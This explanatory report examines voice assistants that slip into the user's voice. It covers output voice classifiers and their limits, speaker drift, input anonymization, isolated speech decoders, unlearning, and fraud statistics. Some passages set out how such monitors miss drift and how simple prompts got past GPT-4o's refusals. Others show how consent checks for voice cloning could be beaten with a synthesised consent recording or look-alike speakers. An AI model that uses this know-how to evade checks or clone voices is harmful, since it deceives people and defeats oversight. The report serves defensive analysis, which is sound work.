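Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were real deviations, so about 4 in 100 alarms were false in English and 5 in 100 in other languages. The perfect recall matches OpenAI's statement that the system catches "100% of meaningful deviations". OpenAI concludes from this that the remaining risk is minimal.

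The strength of that result depends on the number of deviations in the test, which OpenAI does not disclose. If a classifier catches all of *n* independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A classifier with a perfect score on 30 examples could therefore still miss about 10% of deviations, and one with a perfect score on 3,000 could miss about 0.1%.

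The test set contained speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Only the clips with a voice from the prompt resemble user-voice imitation, and they may have been the hardest to collect, since OpenAI rarely observed the failure. The other material may have been easier to classify, because OpenAI knew its own preset voices in advance and a human recording can differ from the assistant's speech in sound quality as well as in speaker. If the set included only 20 clips of imitation, the true miss rate for imitation could be as high as 15%, even though the classifier caught all 20.

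OpenAI also does not define a "meaningful" deviation, give the threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm, or say how much of the wrong voice a user might hear before the audio stops. It also omits an important figure, the share of test conversations that contained a deviation.

### How many cut-offs would be justified?

Precision depends on how common deviations are in the test set, so it can't be carried over directly to real conversations. Let *d* be the share of test conversations that contain a deviation, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal conversations that the classifier wrongly ends. With perfect recall,

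precision = *d* / (*d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)).

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

*f* = *d* / (1 − *d*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

For English, the last factor is 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. If half the test conversations contained a deviation, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 1 and the false-alarm rate is about 4.2%.

Suppose that in real use one conversation in 10,000 contains a deviation. This rate is invented, because OpenAI has published none. The classifier would catch the one real case, and the number of false alarms would depend on the make-up of the test set:

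| Share of test conversations with a deviation | Implied false-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 real conversations | Cut-offs that would be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 417 | 1 in 418 |
| 10% | 0.46% | 46 | 1 in 47 |
| 1% | 0.042% | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.04 | 24 in 25 |

A classifier with the published precision of 0.96 could therefore be right about nearly all of the calls it ends, or almost none of them.

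The published figures are not enough to tell which row is closest, but two points favour the upper rows. OpenAI describes a test set assembled from several kinds of deviation, which suggests that deviations made up a sizeable share of it. At the assumed natural rate, a set would also have needed a million conversations to include 100 deviations. However, if half of the test set were deviations, the classifier would wrongly end 4.2% of English conversations (about one in 24) and 5.3% of those in other languages. OpenAI mentions needless disconnections only in other languages, which would be odd if the rates were so close. The English and non-English sets may have had different shares of deviations, or OpenAI may have noticed the problem in data that it did not publish.

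Longer calls would also have more false alarms, because each extra minute is another chance for one. If the rate is 4.2% for conversations of the length OpenAI tested, and false alarms are equally likely at every moment, the rate would be about 12% for conversations three times as long (1 − (1 − 0.042)³). OpenAI does not give the length of its test conversations either.

False alarms may be acceptable, because a dropped call is a nuisance, while an assistant that suddenly speaks in the user's own voice could be frightening. In the top row of the table, the classifier ends 417 normal calls for every imitation it stops, so it would be worthwhile only if one imitation does more harm than 417 dropped calls. In the third row, one imitation would only need to do more harm than four dropped calls.

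OpenAI does not explain why needless disconnections are a problem outside English. A preset voice may sound somewhat different in another language, and the classifier may wrongly flag this as a change of speaker. A safeguard that works well in English would then make the product less reliable for speakers of other languages. OpenAI called this an area of active improvement in 2024, but it has published no later scores.

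### What a classifier can miss

A classifier needs some audio before it can judge a voice, and Yin and colleagues found that half a second gives much less reliable results than two seconds. A developer can hold the audio back until there is enough to check, but this slows the conversation. If GPT-4o generated sound no faster than the app played it, holding back the first second would raise its average response time from about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. If the developer plays the audio at once instead, users will sometimes hear the beginning of a wrong voice.

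A turn-based model can largely avoid this choice if it generates speech faster than the app plays it, because after the first moments of a reply, the check can run ahead of what the user hears. In OpenAI's clip, the voice changed partway through a reply, so a lead of a second or two might have been enough to stop it in time. A full-duplex model such as Moshi can't generate speech in advance, because each frame depends on what the user is doing at that moment. The same limit probably applies to GPT-Live, which would make output checks harder in the kind of model OpenAI now uses.

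The classifier could miss an imitation of a user who already sounds like the preset voice because, according to OpenAI's description, it compared the output only with the preset. The change in voice would be small and so less alarming, but close matches are probably not very rare, since listeners in Tang and Groh's study often mistook similar speakers for one person. Comparing the output with the user's voice as well would help, since the encoders that Lee and colleagues tested were much better at choosing between candidate voices than at applying a threshold. But OpenAI would then have to compute a speaker embedding for every user, which raises privacy concerns.

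Slow drift is hard for a classifier to detect because the threshold has to allow for normal variation. People sound different when they laugh or whisper, and developers now ask assistants for a wide range of speaking styles. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) includes the sample instruction "speak empathetically in a French accent". A classifier that is too strict would cut off a model for following this instruction.

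The scores that Kim and colleagues measured in ten-minute conversations show why it is hard to choose a threshold. PersonaPlex's average similarity to its opening voice would have passed a threshold of 0.5 until the seventh minute, when it fell to 0.437. Moshi's would have passed throughout, although its voice drifted steadily. A threshold of 0.7 would have flagged PersonaPlex in the fourth minute and Moshi in the second, when Moshi's similarity was 0.682 and its words were clear. These are averages from one encoder, and OpenAI's classifier may separate voices better. But any classifier with a fixed threshold will miss some drift or stop some normal speech.

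A classifier built on speaker embeddings would probably also miss an assistant that picks up the user's pace, because embeddings hardly register speaking rate.

An output classifier protects only people who use a system that includes one. The classifier is separate from the network, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Moshi or PersonaPlex, can run the model without it. That leaves only the effect of the model's design and training. Kyutai's test of Moshi comes closest to measuring that effect, since it measured the model's own speech.

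### Which voices may an assistant use in 2026?

The rules now differ between consumer apps, where people choose from a list, and developer interfaces, some of which also accept new voices:

| Product | Preset voices | Other voices |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 24, of which 15 are for particular languages | None listed |
| GPT-Live for developers | A range of accents, dialects and languages | From a text description, or from a recording with OpenAI's approval |
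| OpenAI's Realtime API | 10 | From a recording with OpenAI's approval |
| Google's Gemini Live API | 30 | From a recording of 10 to 20 seconds |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 16 | None listed |

The ChatGPT voices appear on the help page OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*. A user who picks another voice during a conversation starts a new call.

OpenAI has loosened its rules for developers. The Realtime API launched in October 2024 with six preset voices, and in August 2025 OpenAI still said it used presets to protect against impersonation. Now any customer can describe a voice in writing and have GPT-Live speak in it, according to OpenAI's current developer guide. An organisation can save up to 100 such voices. The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or fictional character.

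OpenAI places more restrictions on copying a voice from a recording. Only eligible customers can do it, they have to apply through its sales team, and each organisation is limited to 20 voices. The speaker must also record a set statement of consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker in the sample doesn't match the one in the consent recording. This verifies the speaker's identity when the customer creates the voice, not while the assistant is speaking.

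Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* describes a simpler procedure. The developer sends a short recording with the settings at the start of a session, and the model speaks in that voice without any earlier upload or training. The guide gives tips for making a good recording but doesn't include a consent step or a check of the voice during the call.

People who use Google's Gemini app still choose from a list of voices, which grew by 66 regional ones in November 2026. They may later be able to describe the voice they want in words. *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that the Google app's code contains text for an unreleased feature that would allow this.

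Amazon has kept to a fixed set of voices for Nova 2 Sonic. AWS's *Language support and multilingual capabilities* lists 16, two of which can speak all the supported languages.

Custom voices make an output classifier harder to build. With a short fixed list of voices, a company can collect hours of speech in each one and train the classifier to recognise it. For a custom voice, it may have only a sample of up to 60 seconds at OpenAI, or 20 at Google. The classifier then has to compare the assistant's speech with a voice that wasn't in its training data. A company could generate more speech in the new voice to use as a reference, but the reference would then include any errors in the copy.

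GPT-Live's voice depends partly on the session instructions as well as on the voice setting. OpenAI advises developers to repeat the written description of the voice in those instructions, which come at the beginning of the context, and to name the accent there if they want a particular one. Spoken models tend to follow style instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, so the qualities set this way may be less stable in long calls.

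### Does any company still check the voice during a call?

OpenAI may run its voice classifier on developers' applications, but its recent documents do not confirm it. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) that these applications would have the same audio safety infrastructure as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which presumably included the classifier. Its August 2025 announcement mentions classifiers that can halt a conversation, but only for breaking the rules on harmful content.

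For GPT-Live, OpenAI describes checks on the model's output during the conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. A wrong voice might count as unsafe, but OpenAI doesn't mention a voice check or report scores for one. At launch, OpenAI mentioned unspecified safeguards against imitating real people, which could include such a check. OpenAI may also have dropped the classifier because red teamers found that GPT-Live followed the rules on voice cloning without any system-level safeguards.

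OpenAI's help page lists usage limits, session length and a full context as reasons why a voice conversation may end. It doesn't mention a voice mismatch, but it also omits the safety cut-offs described in the GPT-Live system card, so the list is incomplete and can't settle whether a mismatch ends a conversation. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode, the only mode for which it has published classifier scores, from ChatGPT on 11 December 2026.

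In its June 2025 report on the first Nova Sonic, Amazon wrote that before release it had verified that generated voices stayed faithful to their predefined profiles, in single exchanges and longer conversations. Its red teamers also looked for "voice drift and imitation". The report gives no results for either test and describes no live check of the speaker. Amazon's output moderation was meant to catch unsafe content. Amazon did not mention voice fidelity when it described its safety tests for the Nova 2 models in December 2025.

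Amazon's later updates show that a fixed voice list had not prevented drift. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, an update in May 2026 reduced speaker drift by 52% on an internal set of customer-service conversations, leaving nearly half of it. AWS gives no absolute rate, so drift could have fallen from 10% of conversations to 4.8%, or from 0.1% to 0.048%.

The only evidence for Google is a complaint from outside the company. In *Field report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a team working on live translation of church services reported that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate ignored the selected voice and that the voice drifted within a session. The team had rechecked its findings on real sermon recordings in July 2026. The model was a preview for translation, not an assistant, and services of 60 to 90 minutes are a demanding test. If Google checked the model's voice, the check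 did not prevent the changes the team heard.

The complaint about gpt-realtime-mini in *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence* is harder to interpret. The developer chose the "marin" preset but sometimes heard a male voice, which a classifier enforcing that preset should have blocked. Perhaps no such classifier was running, or it accepted any voice on the approved list. A software fault may also have passed the wrong preset to both the model and the classifier, in which case the classifier would have detected no mismatch.

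Developers who need a dependable voice can add their own check, and OpenAI provides tools for adding safeguards to voice applications. They already have the assistant's audio and can record a reference in the chosen voice, so they could compare the two throughout a call without analysing the user's voice. Like OpenAI, they would have to choose a threshold, but they could measure the false-alarm rate on their own calls. If the check detected a different voice, they could avoid ending the call, for example by starting a new session with a written summary of the conversation.

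## Can a model be built so that it cannot copy the user's voice?

A model can't copy a voice that never reaches the part of it that generates sound. Some recent systems therefore use a separate speech decoder that receives only the text of the reply and a chosen voice. Developers can also disguise the user's voice before the model receives it, or try to train the copying ability out of the model, but nobody seems to have tested either method against unrequested imitation. All three approaches have a drawback, usually the loss of some of the tone and emotion that made end-to-end models attractive.

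### Disguising the user's voice at the input

Speaker anonymization makes speech sound like somebody else's voice without changing the words. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied it to two full-duplex models, Moshi and SALM-Duplex.

The researchers first checked how much these models retain about who is speaking. They trained a speaker verifier on the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes audio, instead of on sound. A high equal error rate is good here because it means the hidden states reveal little about the user. Moshi's rate was 6.4% and was about the same in the first, middle and last layers, so detailed information about the user's voice is still present where Moshi predicts its next sound. This doesn't show that Moshi uses the information when it speaks.

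SALM-Duplex revealed less about the user's identity, with an error rate of 28.5%. Its audio encoder comes from a speech recogniser, which learns to focus on words and ignore differences between speakers. Replacing it with an encoder trained to reconstruct sound lowered the error rate to 11.2%, meaning the model revealed more. The recogniser's encoder also led to better answers, so hiding part of the user's identity doesn't have to make an assistant worse.

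The anonymizer in this study, Stream-Voice-Anon, is itself a language model that copies voices. Kuzmin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-Voice-Anon*, describe how it works:

1. Before the call, the system makes up a target voice. It averages the speaker embeddings of one or more recordings of other people, then mixes in a random embedding with a weight of 10%.
2. During the call, an encoder replaces each frame of the user's speech, about 46 milliseconds, with one of 8,192 content codes. That comes to about 280 bits per second, a quarter of what Mimi uses, which leaves little room for the voice.
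3. A language model turns the content codes into acoustic tokens in the target voice, running a few frames behind the user. A decoder then converts the tokens into sound.

The delay can be as low as 180 milliseconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. In the full-duplex study, the researchers either played the anonymized sound to an unchanged model or fed the anonymized tokens directly into a retrained SALM-Duplex. The answer scores below are automatic ratings of meaning, where higher is better:

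| Model | User's voice | Equal error rate | Score, text answers | Score, spoken answers | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Original | 6.4% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 s |
| Moshi | Anonymized sound | 36.9% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 s |
| SALM-Duplex, recogniser's encoder | Original | 28.5% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 s |
| SALM-Duplex, recogniser's encoder | Anonymized sound | 34.6% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 s |
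| SALM-Duplex, sound-reconstructing encoder | Original | 11.2% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.44 s |
| SALM-Duplex, sound-reconstructing encoder | Anonymized tokens | 41.0% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.50 s |

The most private version gave the worst answers. Kuzmin and colleagues describe the loss of quality as moderate, at 7% to 22%, but that range covers only text answers. The most private version's spoken answers were 31% worse than those of the same model without anonymization, and 60% worse than those of the original SALM-Duplex. Moshi's success rate at taking its turn also fell from 85% to 72%. The added delay of 0.06 to 0.22 seconds is a smaller problem.

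The researchers scored spoken answers from transcripts and did not measure the assistant's own voice, so any benefit for imitation is an inference. If a model with anonymized input slips into the other speaker's voice, it should produce the made-up voice, because that is the voice in its context. The user would then hear a stranger, which is less disturbing than hearing themselves, but there is no reason to expect slips to become rarer. If the same made-up voice replaced every user's voice, an output classifier could at least learn to recognise it.

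The disguise also leaves traces of the original speaker. Stream-Voice-Anon's equal error rate was 45% to 48%, close to guessing, when the attacker was a verifier trained on ordinary speech, but it fell to between 15% and 19% when the verifier had trained on anonymized speech. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate against this stronger attacker to 32%, with a delay of half a second. For imitation, the weaker attacker is probably more relevant, because users are also accustomed to ordinary speech and are unlikely to notice traces that only a specially trained program can find.

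An anonymizer can even slip back into the user's voice. In *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer*, Muletta, Saaro and colleagues (2026) adapted XTTSv2, a voice-cloning program, and noticed that it sometimes reverted to the original speaker partway through an utterance. They suspect that the network was drawing on the codes of the original speech, which it received to preserve the rhythm and intonation. They ran the output through the program again, up to four times, and kept the version that best balanced disguise and clarity. The first version was the best in only about 20% of cases. This method works for finished recordings but takes too long for live conversation.

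### Keeping the user's voice away from the speech decoder

In NVIDIA's VoiceChat, only the language model receives the user's audio. According to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*, the speech decoder receives the text of the reply and a few control symbols, which mark where a turn starts, where to stay silent and where to stop after an interruption. NVIDIA trained the two parts separately.

The decoder could therefore match the user's voice only by coincidence, or if someone supplied a recording of the user as the voice sample. This is the strongest protection of the three approaches because it depends on how the system's parts are connected rather than on how the model behaves. It doesn't prevent speaker drift, though, since VoiceChat's copied voices drifted without any user audio.

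A separate decoder doesn't have to make the assistant less capable. VoiceChat scored 55.1 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken question answering and instruction following, compared with 30.6 for PersonaPlex, which sends the user's voice through the same network that generates its speech. VoiceChat was slower to take its turn, at 448 milliseconds compared with 170 for PersonaPlex. The two systems use different language models and training data, so these differences may have little to do with the decoder.

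The decoder loses expression, because plain text doesn't indicate how to say something. JD.com's *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) is designed to restore some of it. Its Thinker infers the user's age, gender and emotional state from the audio and writes a reply with instructions for delivery, such as a sigh or a slower pace. Its Talker receives only this text, the instructions and a speaker embedding for the assistant's voice. JD.com acknowledges that the user's exact pitch movements and small hesitations can't reach the Talker, and that passing data between the two parts adds a slight delay.

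In principle, the instructions could carry a little information about the user's voice. If they could express two genders, five age groups and seven emotions, there would be 70 combinations, or about 6 bits of information. Mimi uses 1,100 bits to encode each second of speech. An assistant might therefore sound vaguely like an older woman when talking to one, but it couldn't reproduce her voice.

Other systems have a separate speech generator without isolating it from the user's audio:

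| System | What the speech generator receives | What sets the voice |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceChat | Text of the reply and control symbols | A three-second voice sample |
| JoyAI-Talker | Text of the reply and speaking instructions | A speaker embedding |
| Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent | Text, and hidden states from the main network | A voice sample |
| Covo-Audio | Speech tokens from a model that receives the user's audio | Training on recordings of the voice |
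| Qwen3.5-Omni | Text, and a representation of the user's audio | A preset voice, or a voice sample |

Alibaba deliberately gave its speech generator access to the user's audio. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier open model in the same family, gives "preserving prosody/timbre in speech translation" as one reason. A generator that can preserve a user's timbre for translation could also copy it by mistake in ordinary conversation. The newer model can clone a voice from a sample the user provides, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

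The systems in the third and fourth rows are harder to judge. In *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026), the speech generator receives hidden states, which can reveal the speaker, as the experiments on Moshi showed. But the generator produces only semantic tokens, and another decoder then adds the timbre from the voice sample. This design should block most of the user's voice if the semantic tokens carry little of it.

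Tencent wanted to make custom voices cheaper for its open model Covo-Audio, not to prevent imitation. The *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) explains that an end-to-end model normally needs a lot of high-quality dialogue in each new voice. Tencent instead trained the model on many speakers, then taught it a particular voice by rearranging ordinary text-to-speech recordings into artificial conversations. This makes the voice easier to change, but the model that chooses the speech tokens still receives the user's audio.

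Any decoder that accepts voice samples can also speak in a person's voice on request. A developer could prevent that by training the decoder on a short list of voices and letting customers choose one by number, with no way to supply a recording. NVIDIA's drift results suggest that these voices would also drift less. But the developer would have to retrain the decoder to add a voice.

### Training the ability away

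Researchers have tried to remove text-to-speech models' ability to copy particular people's voices. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, worked with VoiceBox, which copies a voice from a sample of about three seconds. When VoiceBox receives only text, it speaks in a random voice. The researchers had the original model read a text without a sample, then trained a copy of the model to produce that same speech when given a sample of someone whose voice it should not copy. For everyone else, the new model was still trained to match the sample.

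The test removed ten people from the model. Similarity is to the voice in the sample:

| Version of VoiceBox | Ten people to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Trained to answer their samples with random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 |

A similarity of 0.169 is about what two different people score. The middle row matters most for imitation, because it shows that removing someone's recordings from the training data barely changed how well the model copied them. The model can copy voices it wasn't trained on, so deleting data can't prevent an assistant from imitating its users, most of whom were never in the training data.

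Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, developed a method called TruS that needs no training and only one recording of the person. It compares the hidden state *x* that this recording produces with an average over other speakers. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *S* that represents what is distinctive about the person. While the program generates speech, TruS replaces *x* with

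*x* − 1.2 × (*x* · *S*) *S*.

Subtracting the component along *S* once would remove it, so the factor of 1.2 subtracts slightly more than the whole component. On a different program, F5-TTS, this clearly lowered similarity, from 0.668 to 0.488, for people who were not in the training data. That is still well above the 0.169 in the VoiceBox experiment, although the comparison is rough because the programs differ.

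These methods train a model to forget the voices of listed people, but an assistant has to avoid copying users it has never heard before. Kim and colleagues deliberately preserved the model's ability to copy everyone not on the list, which is what makes imitation of users possible. An assistant with preset voices needs to keep only those voices and have no ability to copy any others.

One failed experiment suggests that a model may be able to lose the ability to copy voices and still speak clearly. When Lee and colleagues applied a simpler unlearning method from the VoiceBox study to F5-TTS, the program also lost much of its ability to copy the voices it was supposed to keep copying. Similarity to those voices fell from 0.678 to 0.290, while the word error rate rose only from 2.0% to 2.1%. This loss is bad for a voice-cloning program but could be useful in an assistant with preset voices.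 Nobody has shown that such a model would also ignore the user's voice in a conversation, or that further training would not restore its ability to copy voices.

TruS could also treat each user as a person to forget, since an assistant has a recording of the user as soon as they speak. This is untested, and it might distort the assistant's own voice when the user sounds similar to it.

### Should the model receive the voice at all?

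*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should apply the principle of least privilege. This computer security rule, which dates to at least 1975, gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. A PDF reader, for example, shouldn't have access to the microphone. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only carries out spoken commands should receive a transcript instead of audio, since the user's voice reveals much that the task doesn't require.

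Their experiments with GPT-4o show what a model can do with the extra information. The researchers used recordings of 12 public figures, leaving out clips where the words gave away the speaker. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers, but when it did attempt an identification, its accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump. In another test, 43 synthetic voices said the same sentence about being a great construction worker. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. The sample was small, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none.

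None of these experiments tested imitation, but the argument readily applies to it, because an assistant doesn't need the user's timbre to speak in a preset voice. To the objection that it would be simpler to train models to refuse harmful requests, He and colleagues reply that simple prompts got around GPT-4o's refusals. Refusal training is even less suited to unintended imitation, because there is no request to refuse.

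A better objection is that some tasks need the user's voice. A pronunciation tutor has to analyse how the user speaks, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and translation in the speaker's voice requires copying it. An assistant that can't detect distress in a user's voice may respond badly to someone who says "I'm fine" while crying.

This objection applies most strongly to anonymizing the input. *LiveAnon* reports that an emotion recogniser scored 70% on original speech but 35% to 49% on the output of streaming anonymizers. The 49% came from a version of Stream-Voice-Anon fine-tuned on pairs of neutral and emotional recordings by the same speaker (Kuzmin, Lee and Chng, 2026, *StreamVoiceAnon+*). Without that fine-tuning, the score was 40%.

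The objection is weaker against a separate speech decoder, because the language model can still detect that the user is upset and choose its words to suit. With speaking instructions like JoyAI-Talker's, it can also change the delivery. The main loss is translation in the user's own voice, but a developer could give the decoder that voice only while someone is using the feature. This would fit the principle of least privilege, which allows access when the task requires it.

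However, a separate decoder does not prevent the profiling that worries He and colleagues. JoyAI-Talker estimates each user's age and gender by design. A developer who wants to prevent both imitation and profiling would have to anonymize the input or go back to a transcript. In *X-Talk*, Ma, Yu and Chen (2025) argue that a carefully designed cascaded system can match or beat end-to-end models. If they are right, returning to a transcript might sacrifice less performance than developers assume. In 2025, He and colleagues noted that no one had systematically measured which uses benefit from end-to-end audio, or by how much.

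## How much does this failure add to the risk of voice cloning?

Accidental imitation adds very little to the risk of fraud, because criminals can already clone voices more reliably in other ways. It mainly harms the user, who hears the assistant speak in their voice without their consent. Preset voices probably did more to prevent deliberate cloning in 2024 than they do now, since OpenAI and Google now both offer cloning to customers.

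### One ability, two kinds of harm

OpenAI's GPT-4o system card discusses deliberate voice cloning and unintended imitation under the same heading, "Unauthorized voice generation". Its example of deliberate misuse is a user who uploads a clip of someone and asks for speech in that person's voice, which could help with fraud or spread false information. It then describes the rare cases in which the model imitated its user's voice without being asked.

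The grouping makes technical sense, because both problems depend on GPT-4o's ability to copy a voice from its context and the same safeguards apply to both. But the harms are quite different:

| | Accidental imitation | Deliberate cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Whose voice | The user's | Anyone's, given a recording |
| Who chooses the words | The model | The person doing the cloning |
| Who usually hears it | The user | Someone the cloner wants to deceive |
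| Main harm | Loss of consent, trust and comfort | Fraud and false information |
| Effect of a preset-voice rule | Does not stop the model from slipping | Blocks the direct route |

A model can imitate a user's voice using only the audio already in the conversation, so an incident is not evidence that the company has stored a copy of the voice. But a user who hears the assistant speak in their voice may suspect that the company has, and they have no easy way to check. A single incident could put someone off using the assistant.

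The failure could cause further harm if other people hear the audio. Suppose a company's telephone assistant asks a customer to accept a contract and then says "yes" in the customer's voice. A recording that mixes both sides into one track could appear to show an agreement the customer never gave. This example is hypothetical, but one of the ChatGPT users mentioned earlier reported hearing their voice say something they had not said. Companies could avoid the ambiguity by recording each side on a separate track.

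A fraudster could try to exploit this failure by playing a victim's voice to the assistant as if the victim were the user, but they would have to wait for a rare error and could not choose what the assistant said. An ordinary cloning program will read out any sentence on request. The failure would become useful for fraud only if someone found a reliable way to trigger it, which would let them bypass the preset voices.

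### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its internet crime report for 2025, which came out in April 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losing $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all the internet crime reported to the bureau. Voice cloning plays a different part in each type of scam:

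| Type of scam | Reported losses linked to AI | How criminals may use a false voice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | To fake endorsements by celebrities or executives |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | To back up a fake email from a manager with a phone call |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million | To disguise an applicant in an online interview |
| Distress scams | Just over $5 million | To imitate a relative in an emergency |

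Only distress scams depend mainly on a cloned voice, and they make up about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. One California woman lost more than $5,000 to a scammer who imitated her daughter's voice, according to The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026). If that were a typical loss, $5 million in losses would correspond to about 1,000 victims.

The true figure could be much higher, because the FBI counts a case as AI-related only if the person complaining mentions AI. A parent who never realises that the voice was a clone would not mention it. Some victims may also blame AI for a human impersonator on a bad line, which would inflate the figure, but by less.

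Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of every kind in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2026). Some of these scams may have involved voice clones that nobody noticed. But criminals were impersonating relatives, banks and officials long before cloning was easy, so the total is a poor measure of how much cloning there is.

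People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. That average covers every kind of AI-related scam and probably reflects investment fraud much more than calls from scammers posing as grandchildren.

Tang and Groh's listening test suggests that many people would fall for a clone. But the test can't predict how often scam calls succeed, because a parent who gets a call imitating their child knows the child's voice well but may be frightened and on a poor phone line.

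None of these figures is evidence that criminals used a conversational assistant. The FBI sorts the cases by type of scam, not by software, so no one can tell how many involved a live AI speaker, a prerecorded clip or a human talking through a voice changer.

### From Voice Engine to Google's voice replication

OpenAI was initially reluctant to release voice cloning, citing the risk of misuse. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) introduced Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model that copies a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it to produce ChatGPT's preset voices, but it let only a small group of partners clone voices.

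Those partners had good uses for it. Doctors at a US health system, for instance, gave a young patient a synthetic version of the voice she had lost to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. A total ban on cloning would have prevented this use.

OpenAI proposed two conditions for any wider release of Voice Engine. The service should verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. When it wrote about the model again in June 2024, it still had not committed to a wide release.

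OpenAI then gradually loosened the restrictions. The Decoder reported that a later set of OpenAI audio models for developers still worked only with preset voices, but that the company planned to allow custom ones. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, though still only for eligible customers. By October 2026, those customers could use a cloned voice in GPT-Live. OpenAI now permits, with the speaker's consent, something very close to the example of a dangerous use it gave in 2024. Its current developer guide describes a consent check but does not mention a no-go list.

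Google went further in September 2026 with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a text-to-speech model. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that it can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample after a consent check. Google adds an inaudible SynthID watermark and C2PA credentials, a signed record of where a file came from, to the audio. These measures may help investigators trace a clip afterwards, but a person has no practical way to check either one during a phone call.

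Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS reads scripts aloud and does not hold conversations. Google's Gemini Live API, which does, also accepts a short recording of a new voice, and its guide lists no consent step. Google may run checks that the guide omits, but going by its published descriptions, it is stricter about cloning a voice for narration than for live conversation, which someone impersonating a relative by phone would need.

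### How does a consent check work?

A consent check usually involves two recordings, the voice sample to copy and one of the speaker reading a statement of consent. A speech recogniser checks the words of the statement, and a speaker encoder checks that both recordings come from the same person.

OpenAI's consent check uses a fixed sentence for each of 16 languages. The English one begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the check fails if the speaker departs from the wording. Because the sentence is always the same, a company that obtains a consent recording made for another company's project could try to submit it again.

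Using a new sentence for each request prevents this. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) demonstrates a system in which a language model writes the sentence, naming the cloning model and adding an everyday remark, such as one about the weather. Hugging Face also recommends recording directly from a microphone and refusing uploaded files.

The text-to-speech company Speechify has switched to a similar method. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, developers could previously send the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Since 23 September 2026, the speaker has had to read out a single-use phrase that expires quickly. Voices cloned under the old rule still work, although Speechify has not verified the speakers' consent.

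All these checks share a weakness, which Hugging Face acknowledges when it calls its design "not foolproof". An attacker could clone the victim's voice with a different program, have the clone read the consent statement and submit the result. The two recordings would match because the attacker made one from the other, and a better clone would be more likely to pass. Fresh wording hardly helps, since a text-to-speech program can read any sentence. Requiring live microphone input makes the attack harder, but the attacker might play the clone through a loudspeaker.

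A simpler attack is to find someone who sounds enough like the victim. Suppose that the speaker encoder wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, roughly the equal error rate of the better encoders on full-length English recordings. An attacker who tries 20 different people would get at least one through with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 100 people, the probability is 63%, assuming that each attempt is independent and the service allows unlimited attempts. A service can make this attack much harder by limiting retries and setting a stricter threshold. It can use a stricter threshold than GPT-4o's output classifier could, because a false alarm only means recording the statement again rather than losing a live call.

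Neither the OpenAI and Speechify guides nor the press accounts of Google's check include error rates. To measure reliability, researchers could recruit volunteers and submit four kinds of consent recording: genuine ones, ones synthesised by a rival program, old ones from another project, and ones from people with similar voices. The acceptance rate for the synthesised recordings would be the most important result.

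Even an error-free voice check would not show whether the speaker understood what they were agreeing to. A fraudster might persuade someone to read out the sentence under a pretext. The wording does at least make it clear that the recording is for voice cloning, whereas a request for a voice message can sound innocent.

### Do preset voices still protect anyone?

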